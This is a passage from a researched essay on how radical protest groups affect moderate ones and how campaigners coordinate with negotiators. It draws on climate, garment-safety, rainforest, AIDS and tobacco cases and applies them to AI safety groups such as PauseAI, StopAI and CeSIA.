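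The researchers acknowledge that the set-up favoured a positive result. Participants read about one group right after the other, which made the contrast easy to see. Someone who hears about the two groups in the news weeks apart may blur them together. Nobody in the experiments tried to make people confuse the two groups, though a movement's opponents often do. The researchers expect that opponents could shrink or even reverse the benefit by persuading the public that the two groups were really one. The experiments also never presented the moderate group alone, so they don't show whether it would have done better without the other group.

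### A week of protests on the M25

The best-known test outside the laboratory concerns Just Stop Oil, a British group that campaigned against new oil and gas licences. In November 2022 its members spent a week stopping traffic on the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing the gantries above it. Social Change Lab, which had learned the dates in advance, had the polling company YouGov ask a nationally representative sample about Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group, before and after the protests. Of the 1,741 people in the first survey, 1,415 also answered the second. Markus Ostarek and colleagues published the study in an academic journal in 2024.

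Between the surveys, support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to have warmed to Friends of the Earth. Each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth and 0.14 points more identification with it.

These effects are very small. Average awareness rose by only 0.21 points, so its link with support accounts for about 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in average support. Something else probably produced most of the increase, perhaps the United Nations climate conference COP27, which overlapped with the protests. Social Change Lab accepts that the conference could have raised support for Friends of the Earth overall, but doubts that it explains the link with awareness of Just Stop Oil, because awareness was not linked with support for climate policies. That is a fair point,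 but people who followed the news closely that fortnight probably heard more about both groups. The survey also asked about the groups back to back, which may have sharpened the contrast.

A moderate group can become more popular without gaining support for its policies. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil did not increase support for climate policies, and the estimate was slightly negative but not statistically significant. There were also signs of polarisation. People more aware of Just Stop Oil were more favourable to climate policies if they already identified with Friends of the Earth, and less favourable if they didn't.

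### When the moderate takes the blame

Two of the researchers behind the 2022 experiments had earlier published results that were much less encouraging for disruptive protesters. In *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments on movements including those for animal rights and against Donald Trump and abortion, with 3,399 participants in total, according to Psyciencia. People supported a movement less when its protesters blocked highways or vandalised property. In the later experiments, where the researchers looked more closely at why, people saw such protests as immoral and felt less emotional connection to the protesters, and so identified less with the movement.

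The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different groups. *The activist's dilemma* measured support for the movement whose members did the damage, while the 2022 experiments measured support for a separate group that had done none. Support for a moderate group therefore depends heavily on whether people see it as separate from the group doing the damage.

Experiments suggest that people often judge a movement's radicals separately from the rest of it. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, one of 178 Australian psychology students and one of 511 people in Britain, who read about either a peaceful rally or a blockade with spray paint. The harsher tactics could turn people against the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that they reduced support for the wider climate movement. In *The Radical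 Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave participants fake newspaper articles about a dispute over sustainable catering at a British university (485 people) and an American campaign against fracking (455 people). A radical flank raised support for the moderates in the British case and lowered support for the radicals in the American one. People who sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the tactics.

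Evidence from real news coverage is more mixed. In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) studied two German groups: Fridays for Future, which mostly held authorised demonstrations, and Last Generation, which blocked roads. They used a language model to classify 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments from eight news outlets by their attitude to Fridays for Future, and checked a sample of the classifications against human judgements.

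Over 30-day periods, coverage of Last Generation was followed by warmer treatment of Fridays for Future than coverage of Fridays for Future itself would predict. The researchers found this in news articles from both left-leaning and right-leaning outlets and in comments on left-leaning sites. In comments on right-leaning sites, attitudes to Fridays for Future, the moderate group, worsened. Over longer periods the gains vanished, and comments on left-leaning sites showed a relative loss. People who comment on news sites aren't typical of the public, but these results suggest that a radical group may hurt a moderate one with some audiences. In the American experiments, Republicans and Democrats had reacted in much the same way, perhaps because participants saw neither hostile commentary nor politicians telling them that the two groups were the same.

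British politicians tried to link a moderate party to the radicals. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) recounts how Grant Shapps, then the Conservative energy secretary, called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". Labour and the protesters both wanted to ban new North Sea oil and gas licences. Public opinion moved against a ban during the summer of 2023, mostly among Conservative voters, but by February 2025 it had returned to roughly where it started.

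The researchers doubt that the protests caused even that temporary shift, because so few people knew what Just Stop Oil wanted. In a small survey in July 2023, 83% of 250 respondents had heard of the group, but only 17 could state its demand with reasonable accuracy. People who don't know what a radical group wants can't compare its aims with those of a moderate group, though they may still react to its tactics.

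Labour came to power in 2024 and kept to the ban, so the association did its policy no lasting harm. But the climate movement suffered in another way, because the Conservative government cited Just Stop Oil to justify tougher laws against protest. In a 2023 survey by Berglund and colleagues, only 29% of people favoured prison for non-violent disruption such as blocking a road, but in a 2024 survey specifically about Just Stop Oil's activists, a majority supported their harsh sentences. The police have mainly used the new laws against Just Stop Oil, but the laws apply to other protesters too.

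### What the company cares about

Public support and a company's concession are different outcomes, and evidence about one doesn't settle the other. A company can ignore a moderate group that everyone admires, or concede because a group that hardly anyone likes has made it harder for the company to carry on as before. Feinberg and colleagues based their "dilemma" on this difference, since earlier research had found that extreme protest can pressure institutions effectively even though it puts the public off. Only 16% of people in Britain had a favourable view of Just Stop Oil, yet its demand became government policy, though nobody can say whether that would have happened without the protests.

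The most direct evidence of how companies respond comes from an internet-privacy experiment by Baron, Neale and Rao (2016), in which a greater threat from the harsher group led companies to make the cooperative group better offers. A deal with the cooperative group protected the companies from attack, so they had a reason to make one even if they didn't find the group more likeable. In AI, no outside group can guarantee a developer that protection.

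Psychologists have also studied the police "good cop, bad cop" routine. Hilty and Carnevale (1993) called it the black-hat/white-hat strategy, and found that a tough bargainer followed by a friendly one won larger concessions than bargainers who were friendly throughout. Brodt and Tuchinsky (2000) studied the tactic in negotiating teams whose members took opposing roles. In these studies the two bargainers work for the same side, and a settlement with the friendly one satisfies both. Independent advocacy groups have no such arrangement, so a developer that reaches an agreement with an evaluator such as METR still faces protests from StopAI.

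A very radical group can give a moderate one only limited direct help, because a company will concede little for a settlement that doesn't reduce the pressure on it. The radical group could still help indirectly by worrying legislators or the company's staff, who might then press for terms the company can accept.

### StopAI and the threat to OpenAI

No published experiment seems to test how protest against AI developers affects support for more moderate AI safety groups, so the climate and animal studies are the nearest evidence. They suggest that PauseAI will have a weak effect in either direction, because it has radical aims but keeps its protests legal. StopAI is closer to the groups the experimenters invented.

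StopAI grew out of an informal "No AGI" hashtag on social media. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of work. According to PauseAI, StopAI's founders started the group in 2024 after PauseAI's leaders ruled out illegal protest. In February 2025 police arrested three StopAI protesters for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices.

StopAI has also attacked other people who worry about AI. In February 2025 one of its protesters climbed on stage at a conference of effective altruists, a community that supplies much of AI safety's funding and staff, and called the chair of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust a murderer. In April a protester shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who also warns of AI's dangers. Transformer notes that the group has criticised Eliezer Yudkowsky too, despite his own campaigning. These attacks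 may help the moderates in one respect, because opponents will struggle to present StopAI as part of organisations it publicly insults.

In November 2025 OpenAI reportedly locked down its offices after threats from a person linked to StopAI. According to StopAI, a senior member had renounced nonviolence and assaulted another member who had stopped him from trying to buy weapons. StopAI feared he would attack OpenAI's staff. It denounced him and said it had warned the authorities and AI companies.

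PauseAI US responded that it had not worked with StopAI since that group was founded, and repeated its commitment to nonviolence and the law. But Transformer reported that in 2024 PauseAI had organised a protest with the person StopAI had named. Both statements can be true, since groups in a field this small share people and history, but the public record of that protest makes the disavowal less convincing.

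The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit behind a well-known 2023 statement on extinction risk, had faced a similar problem earlier in 2025. It hired the podcaster John Sherman to run its public engagement, then quickly parted with him when it emerged that he had called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risk. Moderate groups in AI have been quick to distance themselves from violence and from talk of it. The 2022 experiments suggest this is sensible, because a clearer separation should make a moderate group look better by contrast, but nobody has measured whether these disavowals worked.

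A threat of violence doesn't put useful bargaining pressure on a developer. OpenAI could lock its doors and call the police, but no concession to a moderate safety group would have made its staff safer that week. Continued threats would give a developer reason to restrict outsiders' access and treat critics as a security problem, making negotiation harder.

### Leicht's objection and PauseAI's answer

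In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Anton Leicht argues that the danger extends well beyond StopAI, and that even a popular movement that keeps within the law will damage the expert groups that negotiate, research and advise. He reasons that few people outside the field know much about AI safety, so its most visible members will define it for them. He points to the harm the field suffered from its association with the disgraced cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried. He expects protests to attract more coverage than that association did, and opponents to blame the whole field for every misstep.

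Leicht accepts that radical groups can help moderate ones if the public sees them as clearly distinct. He doubts that AI safety can meet this condition, because opponents can trace movement-builders and expert groups to the same funders. He says senior officials in the Trump administration were already watching those funding links and discounting advice that came through them.

He also fears that organised campaigning would make genuine public concern look manufactured. His example is the proposed federal ban on state AI laws, which 99 senators voted to strip from a bill in 2025. He thinks the opposition influenced politicians because they believed it was spontaneous, and that supporters of the ban could have dismissed it if safety groups had spent the previous months organising it. PauseAI did contribute to that campaign, but he considers its part too small to have mattered compared with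 the populist right's. His account of how an organised campaign would have been received is a guess, and politicians often respond to such campaigns. He may still be right that an organised campaign is weaker evidence of wider opinion.

PauseAI's organisers reply that some public movement about AI is coming anyway, because concern is growing without their help. If safety groups stay away, they say, people with other grievances or political purposes will lead it. PauseAI wants to organise that concern around catastrophic risk and a clear demand, while specialist policy groups work out the details and put them to officials. Its organisers also argue that industries routinely organise to protect their interests, but a scattered public needs somebody to organise it.

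This answers part of Leicht's case. If a movement is inevitable, it is better that it be committed to nonviolence and know something about the subject. But that doesn't show that expert groups should be seen with it. Leicht wants funders and policy organisations to avoid associating with the movement, and the flank research supports him on that even if he is wrong about whether PauseAI should exist. He would prefer narrow groups such as Encode, which speaks for young people and has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material, because the public is less likely to identify them with AI safety as a whole.

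In practice the groups are hard to tell apart. Transformer opened its guide by observing that activism against AI can all look the same from outside. PauseAI supporters then complained that the article had labelled them "anti-AI", and it now carries a clarification that the groups don't all oppose every form of AI. If a specialist publication can give the impression that they do, a hostile politician could easily do so on purpose.

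The climate results are also hard to apply to AI because the public knows much less about the groups involved. By late 2022, about nine in ten British adults said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, and half already supported Friends of the Earth, so people could compare the two. AI protests have drawn a few hundred people at most, and the public has even less reason to know METR or Apollo Research. For now, a moderate group probably gains almost nothing among ordinary voters from the contrast with a harsher one, while one violent incident could introduce millions of them to the whole field at once. Any benefit to a moderate is more likely to come from AI developers and the officials who deal with them, because they can tell the groups apart.

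## Who can call off the attack: agreements between campaigners and negotiators

A company that settles wants the attacks to stop, but the negotiator often has no authority over the campaigners who pressured it into negotiating. The campaigners may think the terms are a sell-out and carry on. Movements have therefore had to decide who may stop an attack, when, and in return for what. The four cases here range from close coordination between unions and campaign groups to a movement that disowned the man negotiating on its behalf.

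### Bangladesh after Rana Plaza

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building collapsed outside Dhaka, killing 1,129 garment workers. The factories inside had made clothes for Western companies such as Primark. Within weeks, large clothing brands were signing the Bangladesh Accord, a binding agreement with trade unions on fire and building safety. In *After Rana Plaza*, Reinecke and Donaghey (2015) reconstructed how this happened from 29 interviews, mostly with people at unions, campaign groups and brands.

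Campaign groups did most of the attacking. The Clean Clothes Campaign told shoppers which brands had bought from Rana Plaza. The Workers Rights Consortium worked through students at American and Canadian universities, which license companies to make clothes with their logos. The negotiators were IndustriALL and UNI Global Union, international federations whose member unions represent factory and shop workers. They had little strength in Bangladesh, which had only 222 registered factory unions for its 4,000 to 5,000 garment factories. But in richer countries their member unions already bargained with many of the brands, and the brands' managers there saw them as people they could make a deal with.

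The unions and campaign groups had built a relationship since an earlier factory collapse in 2005. The campaign groups had drafted their own safety agreement, which needed at least four companies to sign, but only two had signed by the time Rana Plaza collapsed.

After the collapse, the two sides decided to insist on a binding agreement, payment by the brands, a role for unions, and independent inspectors who would publish their findings. At a meeting in Eschborn, Germany, they gave the brands until 15 May to sign. The campaigners then held back while IndustriALL led the talks, though they advised on the text. The Workers Rights Consortium gathered evidence of which brands had been buying from Rana Plaza, which some had tried to deny. When companies pushed for a looser statement of principles, IndustriALL refused.

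H&M, the largest buyer of Bangladeshi clothing, signed first, on the day of the deadline. UNI had pressed the company through their existing agreement and through the Swedish shop workers' union. H&M also knew that the Clean Clothes Campaign had been preparing a large campaign against it. Inditex, the Spanish owner of Zara, followed, and eventually more than 180 companies joined.

The companies promised to fund the scheme, each paying up to $500,000 a year, and to keep buying from Bangladesh for five years so that factory owners had a reason to invest in repairs. They also agreed to drop factories that failed inspection. Disputes would go to binding arbitration, and the winner could enforce the award through the courts of the company's own country. Four campaign groups signed only as witnesses and reluctantly accepted a role as observers without a vote.

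It was harder to decide when to stop attacking each company that had not yet signed. Online petition groups at the edge of the alliance were testing a petition against the British fashion chain Topshop while the company was negotiating with the unions. Topshop threatened to walk away from the Accord if anyone campaigned against it in public. The petitioners withdrew, and Topshop signed soon afterwards. The unions' negotiating skill got most of the credit, though an interviewee from the petition group SumOfUs thought the "implicit threat helped focus minds". The unions still found such groups hard to work with because the groups were often unwilling to coordinate.

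Campaigners had less success with Edinburgh Woollen Mill, another British retailer. The Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, and the Clean Clothes Campaign planned a joint protest outside its shops for 24 November 2013. They wanted the company to sign the Accord and to pay into a fund for the victims of Rana Plaza and other disasters. A few days before the protest, the company signed the Accord but did not pay into the fund. The unions cancelled the whole protest and praised the company. This frustrated the Clean Clothes Campaign, which wanted to keep pressing for compensation.

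Reinecke and Donaghey finished their interviews in early 2014, so their study explains how the Accord came about but can't show whether it made factories safer. The Accord covered more than 1,500 factories, with over two million workers. A group of 26 mostly American companies set up a rival scheme without the same legal force. Later researchers have also seen drawbacks in the Accord. Ashwin (2020) describes an argument that it works by combining the brands' power over their suppliers, which weakens the suppliers further and doesn't change how money is divided in the industry.

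Much of the success was also due to the disaster. Many of the same groups had asked for something similar before it and had won only two signatures. Ten years later, a summary in The Loop's *Articles by Juliane Reinecke* still treated it as an open question whether this approach works without a disaster.

### The Great Bear Rainforest

The Rainforest Action Network's campaign against old-growth timber, which persuaded Home Depot and then Lowe's to act, was also part of a fight over the Great Bear Rainforest, which covers about 64,000 square kilometres of the British Columbia coast. Logging companies held the timber rights to much of it. In 1993 police arrested more than 900 people for trying to stop logging at Clayoquot Sound, further south, but the protests won no new legal protection. The Great Bear was also too remote to blockade for long, so Greenpeace, the Rainforest Action Network,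 ForestEthics and other groups targeted the companies that bought the wood.

In *Place of Power*, Smith (2010) tells the story as a campaigner who became a lead negotiator. Customers who bought about a billion dollars' worth of the province's wood each year told the logging companies to end the conflict and the environmental groups to help. The groups believed that buyers would gradually go back to buying as usual if nobody could offer an alternative to industrial logging. Both sides were therefore under pressure. Until then, their meetings had been short and hostile, and had typically ended when somebody stormed out.

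In 2000 the two sides agreed on what they called a standstill. An alliance of logging companies stopped work in more than 100 untouched valleys, and the groups suspended the most aggressive parts of their campaign. The groups stopped asking customers to cancel contracts and instead updated them on the talks. This gave the companies immediate relief, but their biggest customers would hear if they stalled.

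The groups could make this offer because they ran the campaign themselves. They had formed a coalition, the Rainforest Solutions Project, to campaign and negotiate at the same time. It employed a forester, a biologist and an economist. Senior staff from the member groups spoke by phone every week, agreed on positions before each round of talks, and decided who would build a relationship with each company head, minister or Indigenous leader. Smith admits they argued, sometimes ferociously, about strategy, money and who got the publicity.

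In May 2000 two companies, Interfor and West Fraser, walked out of the moratorium talks, according to Greenpeace UK's *Historic milestone reached in protecting Canada's Great Bear Rainforest*. Smith says that the groups resumed campaigning whenever companies left the talks, and Greenpeace (2011) credits its resumed protests with keeping some companies in them. In March 2001 Interfor said that it would stay out of the untouched valleys for a year. In return, it asked the groups to end the campaign aimed at its customers, according to Rainforest Solutions Project's *Interfor halts pristine valley work* (2001).

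Within weeks, a fuller agreement permanently protected 20 valleys and suspended logging in 68 more for up to two years while talks continued. Greenpeace appeared in London with the logging companies and provincial officials to announce the end of its campaign, according to Greenpeace's *Action by British companies protects Canada's Great Bear Rainforest* (2001).

But the campaigners and loggers could not settle the forest's future by themselves. Most of the land was public, and more than two dozen Indigenous peoples, known in Canada as First Nations, had never given up their title to it. The courts gave them power of their own, and some distrusted environmentalists who wanted parks on their territory. Several First Nations formed an alliance in 2000 and negotiated with the province as one government with another. Smith says her side had to widen its aims to include jobs and Indigenous rights,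 which it had previously mentioned mainly in brochures.

The talks took five more years. In 2003 the suspension of logging was due to expire before the scientific reports were ready, and the companies said they would wait for the reports. Rainforest Solutions Project's *Logging moratorium to end soon in contentious rainforest* (2003) shows how uneasy the environmentalists were about relying on this statement. The final agreement of 2006 protected 2.1 million hectares, about a third of the region, and included a $120 million fund for First Nations' conservation work and businesses. In 2009 the province wrote new logging rules for the rest of the region into law.

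Other conservationists attacked the negotiators throughout, and Smith calls some of the attacks "personal and hateful". Some groups left the coalition for good. The deal survived, probably because the groups that had reached Home Depot and the German paper industry were part of it, and critics who couldn't reach those customers were a much smaller problem for logging companies. Smith has an obvious interest in presenting the deal as a success, and the work was far from finished when she wrote. In 2020, four years after a further round of agreements, three of the groups warned that important protections were still significantly delayed, according to the Rainforest Solutions Project.

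### ACT UP and the Treatment Action Group

At ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, people in both roles attended the same meetings. According to an account published by POZ, the group opened its New York meetings by describing itself as one that protested and also met with government and health officials. Anybody could speak, and the meetings were long and loud.

Its specialists sat on the Treatment and Data Committee. Almost none of them had scientific training, but they taught themselves virology and how drugs are approved. They then taught the other members, so that protesters could demand something a company or agency was able to do. *Treatment and Data Committee*, part of a history role-play from fightback.nyc, describes this as the committee's purpose.

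Activists used this method at the International AIDS Conference in Montreal in June 1989. They forced their way into the opening ceremony, and the committee released a 15-page plan for treatment research. Peter Staley, one of the activists, recalls in *25 Years Ago* (2014) that the plan impressed the scientists there. In MEAction's *The Inside/Outside Strategy*, he credits demonstrations and bad publicity with getting the activists into meetings. He adds that most of their targets were government officials, about half of whom cared about the problem and were easy to make feel guilty. Companies under attack are rarely as sympathetic to their critics.

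The activists gained seats on scientific committees and influence over how researchers tested drugs without signing one comprehensive agreement. But as some members spent more time with scientists and drug companies, others grew suspicious of them, and the movement quarrelled over its goals. In January 1992 about a dozen members of the committee left to form the Treatment Action Group (TAG). TAG's *Annals of Crisis* says they left because infighting was distracting them from research and treatment.

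Critics on the left saw the split differently. *ACT-UP and the AIDS Crisis* describes the new body as an invitation-only group of wealthy and influential members. It also accuses small groups inside ACT UP of having planned protests in secret and avoided a debate among the whole membership. If that is right, ACT UP did not fully control its members even before the split, so it could not have promised anyone an end to protests.

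The specialists kept protesting after they left ACT UP. Treatment Action Group's *TAG at Ten* dates the split to 22 January. Five days later, eight TAG members chained themselves to trucks outside the drug company Astra in Massachusetts to protest against the price of foscarnet, a treatment for a viral infection that can blind people with AIDS. The television programme *60 Minutes* covered the protest the following week. TAG could therefore threaten a drug company and promise to stop its own attacks, but it had no say over what ACT UP did next.

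### The tobacco settlement of 1997

By the mid-1990s American states were suing the cigarette companies over the cost of treating sick smokers. The companies began secret talks with the states' attorneys general and other lawyers in the spring of 1997. The negotiators wanted someone to represent public health and picked Matthew Myers, a veteran campaigner at the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids. Lonnie Bristow, a former president of the American Medical Association, joined later. Colleagues had begged both men to stay out of the talks, according to the Multinational Monitor.

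In June the two sides announced a deal. The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, according to Publishers Weekly's *The People vs. Big Tobacco*. They would also accept regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and limits on their advertising. In return they wanted some protection from future lawsuits. Only Congress could grant that protection, so the deal would have little effect until Congress passed a law.

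Much of the anti-smoking movement turned against Myers. Washington Monthly's *What Were They Smoking* (2001) describes two sets of opponents. Stanton Glantz, a University of California researcher who had helped publish thousands of the industry's internal documents, wanted to bankrupt the companies and trusted local campaigns more than Congress. Others, including the former surgeon general C. Everett Koop and the former FDA head David Kessler, were willing to work through Congress but kept asking for tougher terms. One group handed out "wanted" posters of Myers outside his office. The group also falsely suggested that his organisation expected to make millions from running the settlement fund.

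The deal came closer to becoming law than this suggests. In 1998 a Senate committee under John McCain approved a bill 19 to 1, and President Clinton supported it. As the bill moved through Congress, the payments rose and the legal protection shrank. The industry dropped its request for broad immunity and asked instead for annual limits on what it could lose in court. It eventually withdrew its support, and the bill died. The states reached their own, weaker settlement that year, and spent most of the money on things other than reducing smoking.

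In *Smoke in Their Eyes* (2001), Michael Pertschuk, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission who knew the people involved, calls this a lost opportunity. He accepts that the industry's lobbying did great damage to the bill but, Publishers Weekly reports, concludes that the movement's own leaders struck the "killing blows". He also faults Myers for failing to keep important allies informed in the early stages. One activist said that Stan Glantz "filled the void" during that period, when "the center was silent".

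Glantz denied that there was much to lose. In CorpWatch's *Dr. Stan Glantz on The Tobacco Settlement*, he argued that the advertising limits would lock in the lead of the two biggest companies, Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds. He also said that the settlement would free the companies from the worst of their legal danger at home, so they could concentrate on selling cigarettes to the rest of the world. On this view, the opponents had stopped the industry from buying its way out of trouble.

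It is hard to say who was right, because nobody knows how well the law would have worked. Pertschuk defends Myers in his book, and the Washington Monthly's reviewer is openly impatient with people who won't compromise. Congress gave the FDA power over tobacco in 2009 without giving the companies immunity, which supports Glantz's case, but smokers waited eleven more years for that regulation.

For the division of labour, what each negotiator could deliver matters more than the opponents' motives. The attorneys general could end their own lawsuits, but Myers could not end any. Presumably the other negotiators wanted him there because his support would help sell the deal to Congress and the public, and that support was worth much less once the movement had disowned him. The companies also had their own reason to leave, since the law would now cost them more and protect them less.

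### Choosing an agent with different values

Economists have long argued that people sometimes do better by handing a decision to someone whose values differ from their own, though Pertschuk's story can make it seem that a movement should only ever send someone who agrees with it. *The Optimal NGO Chief* (Heyes and Oestreich, 2017) applies the economists' argument to the choice of who should run an advocacy group.

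In their model a regulator and an environmental group together determine how much a company suffers for bad conduct. The regulator chooses p, the chance that the conduct becomes public. The group chooses θ, the size of the backlash if it does. A company behaves well when doing so costs it no more than

p × θ.

The regulator cares about the total cost to society, including the cost to business, while the group gives more weight to the environment. A funder can't control the group from day to day but can choose its leader.

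A harsher campaign doesn't always make the regulator more active. With the values the paper uses for most of its results, the regulator does best by setting

p = θ / (0.5 + 2θ²).

If the backlash grows from 0.25 to 0.5, the regulator raises the chance of exposure from 40% to 50%. If the backlash then doubles to 1, the regulator cuts the chance back to 40%, because inspections cost money and fear of the public already makes many companies comply.

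The best choice of chief therefore depends on how easily the public becomes angry. When the public is easy to rouse, a funder who cares only about the environment should pick a chief who is friendlier to business than the funder. The chief campaigns less, which saves money, and the regulator partly compensates by inspecting more. When the public is hard to rouse, campaigning encourages inspection, so a business-friendly funder should pick a greener chief who will campaign harder. In between, both kinds of funder choose somebody closer to the middle. This may be why some mild-mannered people donate to Greenpeace, while some committed environmentalists support the more businesslike WWF.

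The model doesn't include bargaining with a company, so it can't be used to decide whom a movement should send into talks. It does show that an agent whose values differ from the funder's need not be a traitor, and may serve the funder better than one who shares those values exactly. But in the model, the funder chooses the chief and knows in advance how the chief will behave. Myers was chosen by the people negotiating the settlement, not by the anti-smoking movement.

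### Conditions for a deal that holds

Comparing the four cases suggests five conditions that make a deal more likely to be reached and kept. Four cases can't prove what a movement needs, especially when participants supplied much of the evidence.

| Condition | Bangladesh Accord | Great Bear Rainforest | ACT UP and TAG | Tobacco settlement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared minimum terms | Agreed before the main talks | Agreed within the coalition, then widened | Disputed by 1992 | None on legal protection |
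| Information passed between the roles | Almost daily contact | Weekly calls and shared staff | Open meetings, but some secret planning | Allies left uninformed early on |
| Power to suspend the attack | By persuasion, company by company | Yes, for the coalition's own campaigns | TAG could stop only its own protests | Only the states' own lawsuits |
| A threat that can return | Yes, though public anger fades | Yes, and the groups used it | Yes | Yes, but the companies wanted the law to limit it |
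| Enforceable terms | Binding arbitration | Provincial law, in stages | No single agreement | Depended on Congress, which passed no law |

The Accord and the tobacco settlement are the best evidence that shared minimum terms help. The unions and the Clean Clothes Campaign knew what they would refuse, so IndustriALL could turn down a weaker text without wondering whether its allies would have accepted it. Glantz and Myers disagreed about whether the tobacco companies should get any legal protection, and skilled negotiating could not have resolved that disagreement.

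The shared terms do not have to cover everything. The Great Bear coalition began with little more than a demand to protect untouched valleys and added most of its other aims during the talks. But anything left out can cause trouble later, as the victims' fund did at Edinburgh Woollen Mill.

Keeping allies informed is easier than getting them to agree, and Myers's failure to do it clearly hurt him. If he had told more people what he was doing, he might have kept some of those who felt shut out. He would hardly have won over Glantz, who understood the deal and hated it. Good communication also failed to prevent a split in ACT UP, whose specialists had explained their work to the membership for years. Companies often insist on secrecy too, so a negotiator may have to choose between keeping allies informed and staying in the talks.

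The power to suspend an attack mattered most in the Great Bear case, where the coalition offered the companies a pause in attacks it controlled. The unions in the Accord had less of this power because they had to persuade other groups to wait. Persuasion was enough in the Topshop case, but it might not have been if the petition group had been less cooperative.

ACT UP is the main case against this condition. Its specialists won meetings even though they couldn't promise that every protest would stop. They had expertise to offer, and many of the officials they met already wanted to help. A negotiator who can offer something else of value can manage without controlling the protesters. The attorneys general who settled OpenAI's restructuring, for example, could offer legal approval but had no power to quiet its critics.

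A movement can't gain the power to call off an attack simply by giving orders, as PauseAI's split with the founders of StopAI showed. If a group promises a company peace, its angriest members may leave and continue the attack, and the company will then think its concessions achieved nothing. The Great Bear companies seem to have accepted that risk because few outsiders could do them the same harm. In AI, one person with a grievance can frighten a developer's staff, so no group can make a comparable promise about the most alarming kind of attack.

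All four cases support keeping the ability to resume an attack, but they also show that doing so limits what companies will offer. The Great Bear groups suspended their campaign and restarted it when companies walked out. The pause was a good trade for them because they could resume the campaign later, but no one could replace a thousand-year-old tree once it was cut down. The tobacco companies wanted a law that would permanently limit what they could lose in court. A company will offer the most for an agreement that leaves campaigners least able to make it keep its promises, so the two sides usually have to settle for something temporary or conditional.

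Enforceable terms reduce that problem, because a court or regulator can act when campaigners have lost interest. Both the Accord and the Great Bear agreement moved from promises towards legal duties. But TAG gained influence without enforceable terms, and the delays in British Columbia show that legal backing doesn't ensure prompt delivery.

A deal that needs a new law also needs the legislature's approval. In British Columbia, the province and the First Nations held their own talks before the final agreement, so the people who had to approve it had already helped to shape it. The tobacco negotiators announced their terms before taking them to Congress, where opponents on every side could reopen them.

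## What access gives the negotiator and what it costs

A negotiator who has no power over the protesters can still get a meeting by being useful, as ACT UP's drug specialists did. With access, the negotiator learns about plans early, gets a hearing before decisions are final, and sometimes writes part of a document. In return, the company or official usually expects confidentiality and some restraint in public, and often wants credit for having listened.

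This can be a good trade, but it carries a risk of capture, in which the negotiator drifts towards the interests of the company it deals with. Capture is hard to detect from outside because negotiators say little in public, whether they are winning concessions or no longer pressing hard for them.

### Private policy work in France

*The invisible side of AI governance* (Charbel-Raphael, 2026) describes such work in detail. Charbel-Raphael co-founded CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, which deals with governments and international bodies such as UNESCO and the EU's AI Office. His account therefore shows what officials give and expect, and developers may give and expect different things.

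He estimates that 70% of CeSIA's work is private memos and letters that outsiders don't see, each written for a single policymaker. One of the three ways he describes of behaving in a meeting is the "bazooka", in which visitors deliver a prepared message whatever the official needs. He thinks this can work with a parliament, which has hundreds of members, but is risky with a government where three or four people matter and all know each other.

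The "useful assistant" finds out what the official is working on and helps with a short note or an introduction, even when the group cares little about the subject. Weeks or months later, the official may call with a question closer to the group's own concern. By then the assistant has become the third type, a trusted advisor.

CeSIA's best example is a UNESCO report on red lines, meaning limits that AI must not cross. The draft covered how people use AI but had almost nothing on how AI systems behave, including the danger that people lose control of them. CeSIA objected and wrote a section on behaviour, which went into the draft. It also helped add questions about whistleblower protection to a questionnaire for AI companies. The questionnaire began at the G7, the group of large rich democracies, and the companies' answers will be public.

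These gains are in wording, and no developer has yet had to change anything because of them. The access also depends on who is in office and may disappear after an election. It requires cautious language, though Charbel-Raphael says an advisor must at some point state what he really believes about the risks or become a sycophant.

A commenter who works in the same French circles thought that nothing pushes people to write better private memos, because a bad one doesn't attract criticism or embarrass its authors as a bad open letter does. With so few people involved, one clumsy group could also ruin access for everyone, and nobody outside would know why. The commenter added that the role of trusted advisor rewards people for not raising anything unwelcome. Charbel-Raphael had already said that CeSIA takes advice from politically experienced people. That may improve its memos, but there is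 still nobody outside to check them.

Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objects to one of CeSIA's main measures of success, which is how often official documents cite its recommendations. Officials tend to adopt wording they already find acceptable, so a high count may show only that CeSIA has adapted to them. The UNESCO section is better evidence of influence because the draft lacked it.

Charbel-Raphael partly accepts a colleague's suggestion that outside pressure made these private gains possible. CeSIA also uses public opinion more directly. In its own poll, French supporters of red lines outnumbered opponents nine to one, and CeSIA can show an official that figure as proof that a measure is politically safe.

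### Arguing with the developers' staff

Buck Shlegeris deals directly with AI developers. He runs Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI control, which means preventing AI systems from causing harm even if they try to. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025), he calls people like himself "moderates" because they look for cheap safety measures that AI companies could adopt now. He contrasts them with "radicals", such as PauseAI, who want costly restrictions on the whole industry.

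He argues that the moderate's role is better for a person's thinking because company staff know the subject well enough to notice a bluff or a weak argument. Radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who know much less and whose attention they first have to catch. A moderate also makes specific requests and can see whether the company acts on them. A PauseAI volunteer replied that his description of radicals didn't match the volunteer's experience.

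Shlegeris accepts that moderates can become too friendly with companies. One commenter thought he underrated this risk, because the better people know and like someone, the harder it is for them to believe that person is doing harm. Another replied that outsiders mostly meet the companies' safety researchers, who generally aren't doing harm, though working at the company may distort their views.

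A more troubling reply is that moderates get their feedback from company staff, who see the situation as their employer does. Over time, moderates may adopt the staff's framing and accept as fixed whatever limits the staff consider fixed. Skill at argument offers little protection, because the people judging the arguments share that framing.

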